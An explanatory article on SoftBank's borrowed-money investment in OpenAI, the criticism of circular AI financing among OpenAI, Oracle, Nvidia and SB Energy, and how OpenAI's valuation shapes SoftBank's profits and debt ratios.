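# SoftBank's investment in OpenAI and the criticism of circular AI financing

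## SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and what critics object to

SoftBank Group is a Tokyo-listed Japanese investment company founded by Masayoshi Son, who still runs it as chairman and chief executive. Between September 2024 and October 2026, it invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and it now owns about 13% of the company. SoftBank borrowed much of the money. Critics often group their objections under the term "circular financing", which means deals in which a company funds a customer or partner that then spends money with it, directly or through others. Some of the objections fit that definition, but others concern the price SoftBank paid or its debts, and would apply even if the financing were not circular.

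SoftBank Group holds its OpenAI shares through an investment fund, SoftBank Vision Fund 2. SoftBank Group is sometimes confused with SoftBank Corp., a separate listed company that operates mobile and broadband services in Japan and whose group also includes Yahoo! JAPAN, the messaging service LINE and the payments business PayPay. Reuters, for example, called the buyer a telecom company when it reported the first OpenAI purchase. SoftBank Group controls SoftBank Corp. and held 40.1% of its votes in March 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *主要な子会社および関連会社* (2026), a list of its main subsidiaries.

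SoftBank Group is mainly a holding company, so its fortunes depend on the value of what it owns. Net asset value and reported profit are two measures of this, and they can move differently. Net asset value is the value of everything SoftBank holds minus its adjusted net debt. It reached a record ¥40.1 trillion in March 2026, which the chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, credits to OpenAI and the chip designer Arm in SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*. Changes in Arm's share price affect net asset value but not reported profit, because SoftBank consolidates Arm's accounts into its own, according to SoftBank Group's *Risk Factors* (2026).

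SoftBank accounts for OpenAI differently because it is only a minority shareholder. It records its shares at fair value, which is their estimated current price, and updates the estimate every quarter. SoftBank adds any increase to its profit as an unrealised gain, meaning a gain on shares it has not sold, and records any decrease as a loss.

SoftBank's profit in the year to March 2026 came from investment gains, mostly on OpenAI. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) lists gains on investments of ¥7.29 trillion and income before tax of ¥6.13 trillion. Gross profit from sales to customers was ¥4.02 trillion, and selling, general and administrative costs were almost the same. Quartz (2026) reported that SoftBank valued its OpenAI shares at $79.6 billion that March, having paid $34.6 billion for them. Net income of ¥5.0 trillion was the highest any Japanese company had recorded, though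 Goto cautioned investors against judging a holding company by accounting profit alone.

### How SoftBank built the stake

SoftBank invested in OpenAI fairly late. Navneet Govil, chief financial officer of the Vision Funds, told Hasan Chowdhury in *One of OpenAI's biggest new investors explains* that SoftBank could have invested in 2023 at a $30 billion valuation. He said it didn't because the funds prefer mid-to-late-stage companies, and OpenAI was still working out how to make money. In *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO*, Alex Clavel (2025) dates the first investment to September 2024. It was $500 million, a small part of a $6.6 billion round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion.

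A funding round has two valuations, and press reports often give only one. The pre-money valuation is what investors think a company is worth just before they put their cash in, and the post-money valuation is what they think it is worth just after. In 2024, OpenAI's pre-money valuation was $150 billion, and $6.6 billion of new cash brought the post-money figure to about $157 billion. In the next round, the figures were $260 billion and $300 billion. The pre-money valuation reached $730 billion in February 2026, 2.8 times what it had been eleven months earlier. Comparing that $730 billion with the more familiar $300 billion post-money figure understates the increase, at about 2.4 times.

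| Date | Amount | Valuation of OpenAI | SoftBank's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $0.5 billion | $150 billion pre-money | $0.5 billion |
| November 2024 | $1.5 billion, for employees' shares | $210 a share, tied to the previous round | $2.2 billion (by March 2025) |
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | $260 billion pre-money | $9.7 billion |
| 26 December 2025 | $22.5 billion | $260 billion pre-money | $34.6 billion |
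| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion pre-money | $44.6 billion |
| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion pre-money | $54.6 billion |
| 1 October 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion pre-money | $64.6 billion |

Invezz's *SoftBank invests $1.5B in OpenAI, enabling employee share monetization* (2024) describes SoftBank's November 2024 offer to buy shares from OpenAI's staff. The money went to the employees who sold their shares, so OpenAI received none of it.

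SoftBank made its big commitment to OpenAI on 31 March 2025, when it promised up to $40 billion. It planned to pass $10 billion of that to co-investors and provide the other $30 billion itself (SoftBank Group, *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2025). Fortune (2025), citing PitchBook data, called it the largest financing round of all time. If OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit arm by the end of the year (or, in certain circumstances, early 2026), SoftBank's second payment would shrink from as much as $30 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, in October 2025.

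SoftBank then paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put the resulting stake at about 11%, with outside co-investors supplying $11 billion, slightly more than planned. SoftBank still paid the March price, although other OpenAI shares were selling at a valuation of $500 billion by September, as Shuli Ren, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, noted in The Star's *Masayoshi Son is going big on OpenAI*. SoftBank also bought shares at that higher price, which probably explains why the purchases it itemised up to December add up to $32.2 billion, $2.4 billion short of the total it gives.

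Two months after the December payment, SoftBank agreed to invest as much again. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), dated 27 February, set out $30 billion in three equal payments for preferred shares that convert to ordinary shares if OpenAI goes public. SoftBank planned to pay at first with bridge loans, short-term loans to be replaced by longer-term financing or repaid through asset sales. It borrowed $10 billion this way for the April payment, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and another $10 billion for July, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). For October it used foreign-currency bonds issued in September. It then cancelled the whole bridge facility and repaid the loans, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese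 summary of SoftBank's November results.

### The sale of the Nvidia shares

Besides borrowing, SoftBank raised cash in October 2025 by selling its entire holding in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, ahead of the $22.5 billion payment due in December. Smith (2025) reports that it sold 32.1 million shares, and Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) puts the proceeds at $5.83 billion, some of it meant for OpenAI. All of the proceeds together would have covered only about a quarter of the December payment.

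The sale surprised investors, partly because SoftBank had been buying Nvidia shares as recently as the first quarter of that year. Ren (2025), in *The Nasdaq Whale's Nvidia Sale Smells Desperate*, called it a sharp U-turn that had renewed concerns about frothy technology valuations. The natural worry was that even Son thought AI shares had peaked. Son gave a different reason at an investment forum in Tokyo in December 2025. Quartz reported him as saying that he had not wanted to sell a single share but needed the money for OpenAI and other investments, and "was crying to sell Nvidia shares". If that is right, the sale is weak evidence of what Son thinks of AI prices. It does show that SoftBank wanted to invest more than its available cash allowed, which is closer to what critics of its borrowing object to.

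### Three charges that need separate evidence

Much of the criticism describes SoftBank's investment in OpenAI as part of a bubble. A bubble is a rise in prices far beyond what the assets can plausibly earn, which lasts as long as buyers expect to sell to someone else for more. People who use the word about SoftBank and OpenAI may mean that the deals create demand that would not otherwise exist, that OpenAI's valuation is inflated, or that SoftBank has borrowed too much against one unlisted company. One of these claims can be true while another is false. OpenAI could have plenty of real customers and still be overpriced. It could also be worth the full $730 billion while SoftBank gets into trouble because its debts fall due before the investment pays off.

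Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, focuses on demand in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)* (2026). He follows the money from Nvidia to OpenAI, then to the cloud companies that rent Nvidia's chips to OpenAI, such as Microsoft and CoreWeave. Those companies buy servers from Taiwanese manufacturers, who buy more chips from Nvidia to put in them. The first step resembles vendor financing, in which a seller lends to or invests in a customer so that the customer can buy from it, but the long chain makes this harder to see.

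Defenders often reply that many other customers want the same chips, so OpenAI's orders are only one part of a large market. Zitron doubts that there is much other demand, citing analysts' estimates that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic account for more than 70% of the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

SoftBank's position differs from Nvidia's. It supplies OpenAI with cash and is increasingly also its landlord, since a SoftBank subsidiary is building data centres for OpenAI to lease. The main question is how much computing power OpenAI would order if its only money came from its own customers and from investors with nothing to sell it. Showing that money flows in a loop doesn't answer this, because a company with strong outside demand might sign the same contracts.

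Ren's September 2025 column is mainly about whether Son was overpaying for OpenAI. SoftBank was then buying shares at nearly twice the price it had agreed to pay about six months earlier. The $500 billion valuation was about 38 times the $13 billion of sales OpenAI expected that year. OpenAI forecast $200 billion of sales for 2030, which would require growth of about 73% a year for five years, and it expected to burn through $115 billion of cash by the end of 2029. Ren could not see how OpenAI would pay for the $300 billion cloud contract it had signed with Oracle, and wrote that a valuation like that "relies on perfect operations".

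Whether that is too pessimistic depends on OpenAI's future revenue and costs, and people can argue either side without mentioning circular deals. But SoftBank complicates the matter because it is one of the largest buyers in the funding rounds that set OpenAI's valuation, and its own profit rises when that valuation does.

In *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, from November 2026, Rajiv Singh objects that SoftBank depends on OpenAI in too many ways at once. OpenAI's valuation supports SoftBank's profit and net asset value, its leases help justify SoftBank's spending on data centres, and the terms of a $10 billion SoftBank loan are tied to the value of its shares. SoftBank has not formally pledged the shares, but a large enough fall in their value can oblige it to put up more cash or repay early. At the end of September, SoftBank valued the $54.6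 billion it had invested by then at $99.6 billion. The unrealised gain was about $45 billion, the same as in March, so the increase in recorded value since then came entirely from the $20 billion of new money SoftBank had put in.

In May, Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026) noted SoftBank's growing reliance on OpenAI while gains elsewhere in its portfolio were lacklustre. In August, Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) asked in *SoftBank's debt-fuelled AI bet faces its reckoning at earnings* how Son would fund tens of billions in AI commitments as existing debt matured. Wilkins (2026) reported in *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion* that the company's September bond sale raised more than $11 billion and was the largest-ever corporate offering of junk bonds (bonds rated below investment grade).

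OpenAI is unlisted, so its shares have no daily market price, and SoftBank can't count on selling a large block of them quickly if a lender wants money. SoftBank acknowledges in its risk disclosures that, as a minority shareholder, it has limited influence over OpenAI's strategy, and that a public offering might come later than it expects, on different terms, or not at all.

Son told shareholders in June 2026 that AI's growth has only begun and that calling it a bubble is "blasphemy against AI" (Tangermann, 2026, *Softbank CEO Who's Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI Says It's "Blasphemy"*). Goto offers a more specific defence of SoftBank's debt, pointing out that its adjusted net debt was 17.0% of the value of its holdings in March 2026, below its self-imposed limit of 25% in normal times.

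## How money moves between SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia

SoftBank has paid its $64.6 billion, but most of the other large sums quoted for these four companies are contracts for future years, spending targets, or plans that the companies later cut.

The largest figure is the $500 billion for Stargate, a plan for AI data centres in the United States that its backers announced at the White House in January 2025. Infomarine describes it as an effort by OpenAI and partners including SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to that much over four years. Adding the $500 billion to the other figures would count some spending twice, because a single data centre can appear in the Stargate total, in a lease and in a chip order. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was under way by January 2026, so Zitron goes too far in calling Stargate "non-existent", but the $500 billion is still only a target.

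### From OpenAI to Oracle and Nvidia

OpenAI's deal with Oracle, which rents out computing power from its data centres, is a firmer commitment. In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing over five years. Most of that money is still to come, and Oracle has to buy chips, many of them from Nvidia, before it can provide the computing. Only part of the $300 billion will go to Nvidia, because Oracle also pays for buildings, power and staff and hopes to make a profit. Oracle's main risk is that OpenAI can't pay after Oracle has bought the equipment.

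Nvidia's investment in OpenAI turns this chain into a loop. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI (NVIDIA, 2025). It would invest in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Data-centre companies use gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, to measure size.

Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI never became a contract. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had told investors it was still at the letter-of-intent stage. By the end of January the talks had broken down after people inside Nvidia raised concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then told reporters in Taipei that the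 $100 billion "was never a commitment", according to Fortune (2026).

A smaller investment replaced it. NeoFeed reported in February 2026 that Nvidia was days away from investing $30 billion in a funding round of more than $100 billion. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) describes Nvidia as a major investor in OpenAI by September, so at least some of that investment seems to have gone through.

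The change matters for the charge of circularity because, under the original plan, OpenAI would have received more of Nvidia's money each time it installed more of Nvidia's equipment. That is close to a seller paying its customer to buy. Money from a general funding round probably leaves OpenAI freer to spend elsewhere, though NeoFeed still expected a large part to go back to Nvidia.

Even if OpenAI spent the full $30 billion on Nvidia equipment within a year, that would be only 6 or 7% of Nvidia's sales at the current rate. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026. It also has other arrangements, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That total includes obligations to suppliers, so it isn't a measure of vendor financing.

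### What comes back to SoftBank

SoftBank sold its Nvidia shares in October 2025, so it no longer gains as a shareholder when OpenAI's spending reaches Nvidia. SoftBank's cash comes back to it more directly only when OpenAI pays a company that SoftBank owns.

SoftBank pays OpenAI both as an investor and as a customer. In February 2025, the two companies announced that SoftBank's group companies would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products, and that a joint venture would sell them to Japanese businesses. SoftBank might benefit indirectly from its own purchases, because they count towards the sales figures that other investors use to value OpenAI. The full $3 billion would be about 6% of OpenAI's current annualised revenue.

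OpenAI could return money to SoftBank as rent. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, started out developing renewable energy and now plans to build and run data centres. In January 2026, SoftBank and OpenAI each invested $500 million in SB Energy, and OpenAI leased a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, according to OpenAI (2026). Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes a much larger deal in August, under which OpenAI will take eight gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years at a ten-gigawatt campus in Pike County, Ohio.

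On 1 September 2026, SB Energy filed to sell shares to the public and warned in the filing that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI". Zitron calculates from the filing that 99.4% of the capacity SB Energy has under construction or contract is for OpenAI. In an extract from its description of itself on Renaissance Capital, the company names one other data-centre customer, SoftBank. Both customers are also investors in SB Energy.

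SB Energy has earned very little from data centres so far. BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026) reported that the company's revenue rose 66.4% in the first half of 2026, to about $139 million. Nearly all of it came from energy, and the data-centre division brought in just $653,000. Latitude Media (2026) quotes the company's statement that it has no data-centre capacity in operation. SB Energy had not begun building the Ohio campus, which also depends on a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant that another SoftBank affiliate is developing but has not yet financed.

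SB Energy lists a backlog of $439 billion, which is revenue under contract but not yet earned. It expects $1 billion of that in the first two years, $12 billion in the next two and $357 billion, or 81%, after year eight. To earn it, the company will have to spend $178 billion on construction and equipment. Zitron argues that OpenAI would need more than ten times its current revenue to pay, but he seems to be comparing 20 years of rent with one year of revenue. Spread evenly over 20 years, the backlog comes to about $22 billion a year, less than half of OpenAI's current annualised revenue. OpenAI could afford that if it had few other bills, but it has also promised Oracle an average of $60 billion a year.

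SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy its shares on set terms, in return for OpenAI becoming its tenant. The warrants were worth $3.6 billion when issued in January and $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026). SB Energy treats them as a discount on the rent and will deduct their cost from its lease revenue. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports that OpenAI can use about 1.73 million of the roughly 4 million warrants when the share sale closes, and more if SB Energy's market value reaches certain levels. OpenAI should then own a single-digit percentage of the company. The lease therefore supports SB Energy's valuation, and OpenAI gains if that valuation rises. This makes the lease weaker evidence of demand than a lease from a tenant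 with no stake in its landlord.

Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment at the Ohio campus, and it has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. According to Zitron, if SB Energy builds the capacity but nobody else will lease it, and selling the assets raises less than $105 billion, Nvidia covers the difference. If SB Energy never builds it, Nvidia owes nothing. Nvidia has also promised to invest $3 billion in SB Energy, some of it at a 10% discount to the price the public pays, as 李 reported in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*. 李 adds that SB Energy's ability to finance the Ohio campus depends largely on the guarantee.

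SB Energy hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion in its IPO, but in October The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might delay the sale until December or the following year.

### Which links are circular

Several of these links are strictly circular, with money returning to the company that supplied it. The largest, however, is a set of leases, and OpenAI will pay most of the rent in the 2030s and 2040s.

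| Link | Amount | Status in early December 2026 | Circular in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI buys computing from Oracle | $300 billion over five years | Signed, mostly still to be paid | Only to the extent that Nvidia's money pays for it |
| Nvidia invests in OpenAI | $30 billion, after a plan for up to $100 billion | Nvidia is a shareholder; the larger plan is dead | Yes |
| SoftBank buys OpenAI's products | $3 billion a year | Announced | No, because both payments go to OpenAI |
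| OpenAI invests in SB Energy, which buys OpenAI's products | $500 million in, at least $50 million back by the end of 2028 | Investment made | Yes, but small |
| OpenAI rents data centres from SB Energy | Most of a $439 billion backlog | Leases signed, Ohio campus not built | Yes, once OpenAI pays rent |
| Nvidia supports SB Energy | $3 billion of shares and a guarantee of up to $105 billion | Promised | Yes, as a form of vendor financing |

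SoftBank's $64.6 billion investment in OpenAI becomes circular only as OpenAI pays rent to SB Energy. Until then, the bigger problem for SoftBank is how heavily it depends on OpenAI. If OpenAI ran short of money, SoftBank would lose money on its OpenAI shares and SB Energy would lose its main tenant at the same time.

### A worked example of the loop

Circular deals can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose an investor puts $100 into an AI company that has no customers yet. The AI company pays all of it to a cloud provider for computing. The cloud provider spends $60 on chips, and the chip supplier invests $30 of that in the AI company. The AI company spends the $30 the following year, and the pattern repeats.

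| Year | AI company spends | Cloud provider's revenue | Chip supplier's revenue | Supplier reinvests | Cash from outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0 |

In the first year, the cloud provider and chip supplier report combined revenue of 160, though no outside customer has bought anything from the AI company. The chips exist and the cloud provider did supply computing, so nobody has committed fraud. But treating the two companies' sales as separate signs of demand would count the same investor's money twice.

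The loop also shrinks quickly, because only 30% of what the AI company spends comes back to it. Without other funding, its spending falls by 70% a year. To keep spending 100 a year, it needs 70 a year from outside customers.

If a company's contracts require it to spend more each year, its outside revenue has to grow too. Suppose the contracts require spending of 100, then 150, then 225. The company needs 120 from customers in the second year and 180 in the third, with other funding covering the rest. If customers pay only 120 in the third year, the company is 60 short and has to find a new investor or break a contract. Flat revenue can therefore leave a shortfall even when the revenue is large and genuine.

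### OpenAI's revenue against its commitments

Unlike the company in the example, OpenAI has many paying customers. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That is nearly four times the sales it expected for all of 2025. SB Energy's promised purchases are tiny by comparison, and even SoftBank's $3 billion a year is a small share of OpenAI's revenue. The defenders are right that circular deals don't account for most of OpenAI's sales.

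Vendor financing is common. Carmakers, for example, lend to people who buy their cars, which doesn't mean the cars are unwanted. Buyers can repay the loans as long as they have incomes. ITdaily's *Nvidia won’t invest $100 billion in OpenAI after all* argues that investments in AI infrastructure look solid over a three-year horizon, based on orders placed, and that buyers have already paid for part of them. It expresses less confidence that AI can meet investors' very high financial expectations in time.

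The $50 billion was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what OpenAI had expected, which implies an internal forecast of roughly $62 billion. The Journal's sources blamed this at least partly on the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, so the slowdown was abrupt.

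OpenAI replied that it was "still in the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential. It told Fortune that its advertising business was growing fast and that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. These claims don't contradict the Journal's report, which covers the two months after that quarter ended.

Two months is a short period, and annualised revenue is an imprecise measure. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure. Landymore describes it as a mix of current subscription income and projected customer usage, so a change in the projection could move the total. But OpenAI's spending commitments leave little room for a long pause in growth. At $50 billion a year, its revenue would not cover an average year of the Oracle contract. To reach the $200 billion it has forecast for 2030, it needs to grow by at least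 40% a year from here.

Investors currently cover the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its spending. Forlini cites a report by The Information that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. Its full-year revenue will probably be below $50 billion, since sales grew for much of the year, so investors' money may have paid for about half of what OpenAI spent. SoftBank's three payments in 2026 came to $30 billion, or two-thirds of the cash burn. Without that money, or someone else's, OpenAI would have had to order much less computing or draw down its reserves. Critics have a stronger case about OpenAI's dependence on investors than when they suggest that the demand is fake, because OpenAI has real customers but they don't yet pay enough to support what it has agreed to buy.

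The Bank of England is more concerned about how trouble at one company could spread. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to reach others. Much of the money is borrowed. The Bank expects large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also credits AI investment with supporting global growth.

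Share prices already move together in the way the Bank describes. AI stocks fell in October after a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). On 4 December, after the Journal's report, CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia 8%. Nvidia's fall is harder to interpret because Huang had testified to a Senate committee the previous day.

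OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Fortune. That would last almost three years at the 2026 rate of cash burn, or less if its bills from Oracle and others rise as planned. Raising more money may now be harder. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after it reduced both the amount and the valuation it was asking for.

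## How OpenAI's valuation supports SoftBank's profits and borrowing

SoftBank can report a profit on its OpenAI shares in a year when OpenAI loses money and pays SoftBank nothing. This happens if investors pay more for new OpenAI shares than SoftBank had assumed its own were worth.

### From a funding round to a profit

In February 2026, investors agreed to buy new OpenAI shares at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. At that valuation, SoftBank's stake of about 11% was worth about $80 billion, close to the $79.6 billion it recorded for the stake at the end of March. SoftBank's unrealised gain of $45 billion had built up since 2024, but each quarter's profit includes only the increase in that gain since the previous quarter. Parameter puts the Vision Funds' gains for January to March at about $20 billion, nearly all from OpenAI.

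An agreement to buy shares later can also produce a gain. SoftBank gained ¥2.16 trillion on OpenAI between April and September 2025, equal to about three-quarters of its net profit, according to figures from Jiji Press. It had paid only about $9.7 billion for its shares by then, and their price had not risen enough to explain a gain of more than $14 billion. Some of the gain probably came from SoftBank's agreement to buy another $22.5 billion of shares at the March 2025 price, which became valuable once other buyers were paying nearly twice as much.

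In the same six months of 2026, OpenAI added nothing to SoftBank's profit on balance, because the unrealised gain stayed at about $45 billion. Goto, the finance chief, said the gains from April to June came mainly from the chipmaker Intel and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to a transcript in AllMind AI's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call* (2026). Vision Fund 2, which holds the OpenAI shares, contributed to a small loss that he blamed mainly on PayPay. Before the August results, Stanciuc had written that the rising value of the OpenAI stake would make SoftBank's profit for the quarter look better. ABC News' *Japanese tech company SoftBank Group sees profit drop despite AI investments* (2026) reported that SoftBank's profit for the quarter fell 18% from a year earlier, to ¥347 billion, because higher costs outweighed its investment gains.

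Share prices of listed AI companies moved much more over those six months than the value SoftBank recorded for OpenAI. An unlisted company's recorded value can stay the same for months after investors have changed their minds about what it is worth, then rise or fall sharply at the next funding round.

### Who set the price

SoftBank co-led the round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion post-money, so it helped set the price that raised the value of its existing shares. At the $500 billion valuation of autumn 2025, an 11% stake would have been worth $55 billion. At $730 billion, it was worth about $25 billion more.

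The higher price also meant that SoftBank got a smaller stake for its money. Its new $30 billion bought about 3.5% of OpenAI, but would have bought about 4.8% if the pre-money valuation had stayed at $500 billion and OpenAI had raised the same amount. An investor interested only in long-term returns would want the lower price, but SoftBank also has to report profits and reassure lenders, so it may not mind paying more. This mixed incentive isn't evidence that SoftBank pushed the price up.

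Defenders can reply that other investors paid the same price. According to 赵's *单日大跌超10%，软银重押OpenAI的代价开始显现？*, the round raised $122 billion, so SoftBank supplied about a quarter of it. Shortly before the round, Goto said in SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY2025 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2026) that recent funding rounds had begun to produce some consensus about OpenAI's value.

The other investors' purchases are good evidence that SoftBank didn't invent the valuation, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI is worth, because some of them had their own reasons to invest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that OpenAI runs on. A funding round also tests the price of only the shares on sale, so nobody knows what SoftBank would get if it tried to sell its whole 13% stake.

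### The loans and bonds

SoftBank paid for much of its 2026 investment with a $40 billion bridge loan. The loan, which it signed on 27 March with JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Japan's three largest banks, was unsecured and due on 25 March 2027, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank drew $30 billion and spent $20 billion of it on OpenAI shares in April and July. The other $10 billion presumably went to general corporate purposes, which the agreement also allowed. SoftBank had repaid $4.1 billion by early September, and announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September.

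Much of that $25.9 billion probably came from two new loans. In August, SoftBank borrowed $10 billion in a deal tied to the value of its OpenAI shares. Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) described the shares as collateral and noted that SoftBank had bought some of them with money from many of the same lenders. The formal collateral is a cash account, according to Singh, but the terms tied to the share price make the deal work much like a margin loan.

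In May, SoftBank cut the amount it was seeking for this loan from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders were reluctant, 赵 reported. The $10 billion it eventually raised is about a tenth of the recorded value of its OpenAI shares. By comparison, Goto said in February that SoftBank could borrow roughly 20% to 40% of the value of its shares in Arm and SoftBank Corp. SoftBank may not have asked for more, but the lenders' reluctance in May suggests that they don't fully accept its valuation of OpenAI.

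The second loan, in September, was a two-year loan of $11.87 billion from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). SoftBank had asked for $10 billion. Outlook Business reported that the proposed interest rate was about 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight dollar loans, and that SoftBank might use some of the money to repay the bridge loan. The margin above SOFR alone would cost about $330 million a year.

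Together, the two loans cover 84% of the $25.9 billion. If SoftBank used all of both, it found only about $4 billion elsewhere.

SoftBank can't have used September's record junk bond for this. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* that on 15 September SoftBank was still meeting investors about the bond. Webull had described the planned bond as a way to refinance the bridge loan, but SoftBank paid for its October investment in OpenAI with foreign-currency bonds issued in September. Most of the junk bond therefore seems to have been additional borrowing.

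| Borrowing in 2026 | Amount | Main terms | What SoftBank did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan, March | $30 billion drawn of $40 billion | No collateral, due March 2027 | Bought OpenAI shares; since repaid, probably mostly with new loans |
| Loan tied to OpenAI shares, August | $10 billion | Cash account as collateral; more cash or early repayment if the shares fall | Probably replaced part of the bridge loan |
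| Bank loan, September | $11.87 billion | Two years | Probably replaced part of the bridge loan |
| Junk bond, September | More than $11 billion | Rated below investment grade | Appears to have paid for October's OpenAI shares |

SoftBank repaid the bridge loan mostly with new debt, which gave it more time because the September loan isn't due until 2028. It also refinances some of its ordinary debt. SoftBank Group's *Issuance of the 68th and 69th Unsecured Straight Corporate Bonds* (2026) describes bonds sold in August to repay another bond due in September. SoftBank has paid off other bonds with cash, which is partly why its cash fell from ¥3.5 trillion in March to ¥2.3 trillion in June.

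SoftBank can't pay interest with unrealised gains. The group's finance costs, including those of its subsidiaries, rose by a third to ¥772 billion (about $4.8 billion) in the year to March 2026. The Vision Funds have recently been raising about $1.5 billion a quarter by selling investments, though some of that money belongs to outside investors. Sales on that scale could cover a large part of the interest, but not another $30 billion investment.

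### How SoftBank measures its debt

SoftBank judges whether it has borrowed too much by its loan-to-value ratio, or LTV:

LTV = adjusted net debt ÷ value of the shares SoftBank holds

SoftBank's policy is to keep its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) below 25% in normal times and never above 35%, even in an emergency. Goto told analysts in February that these limits are internal policy, so lenders can't enforce them. He said LTV might temporarily exceed 25%, and that SoftBank would then explain how it planned to reduce it.

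To see how much depends on OpenAI, suppose a company has holdings worth 100, including 30 in OpenAI, and net debt of 20. The 30 is realistic, because the rating agency S&P estimated that OpenAI would make up about 30% of SoftBank's portfolio after the 2026 investment.

| | OpenAI | Other holdings | Total holdings | Net debt | LTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 70 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
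| OpenAI loses half its value | 15 | 70 | 85 | 20 | 23.5% |
| OpenAI becomes worthless | 0 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 28.6% |
| OpenAI loses half, the rest loses 40% | 15 | 42 | 57 | 20 | 35.1% |

SoftBank could lose its entire investment in OpenAI and stay below the emergency limit. It would be worse off if OpenAI lost half its value and all of SoftBank's other holdings fell too. This is the more relevant danger, because the values of Arm and several other large holdings also depend on enthusiasm for AI.

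SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio (LTV) fell from 17.0% in March 2026 to 13% in June, which Goto called "a very safe level or even too safe". Over the same three months, net asset value rose from ¥40.1 trillion to ¥72.3 trillion. Those figures imply that net debt grew from about ¥8 trillion to about ¥11 trillion, and that LTV fell only because the value of SoftBank's holdings grew faster. By early August, SoftBank's rough estimate of net asset value was down to ¥58.3 trillion, which would put LTV at about 16% if debt were unchanged.

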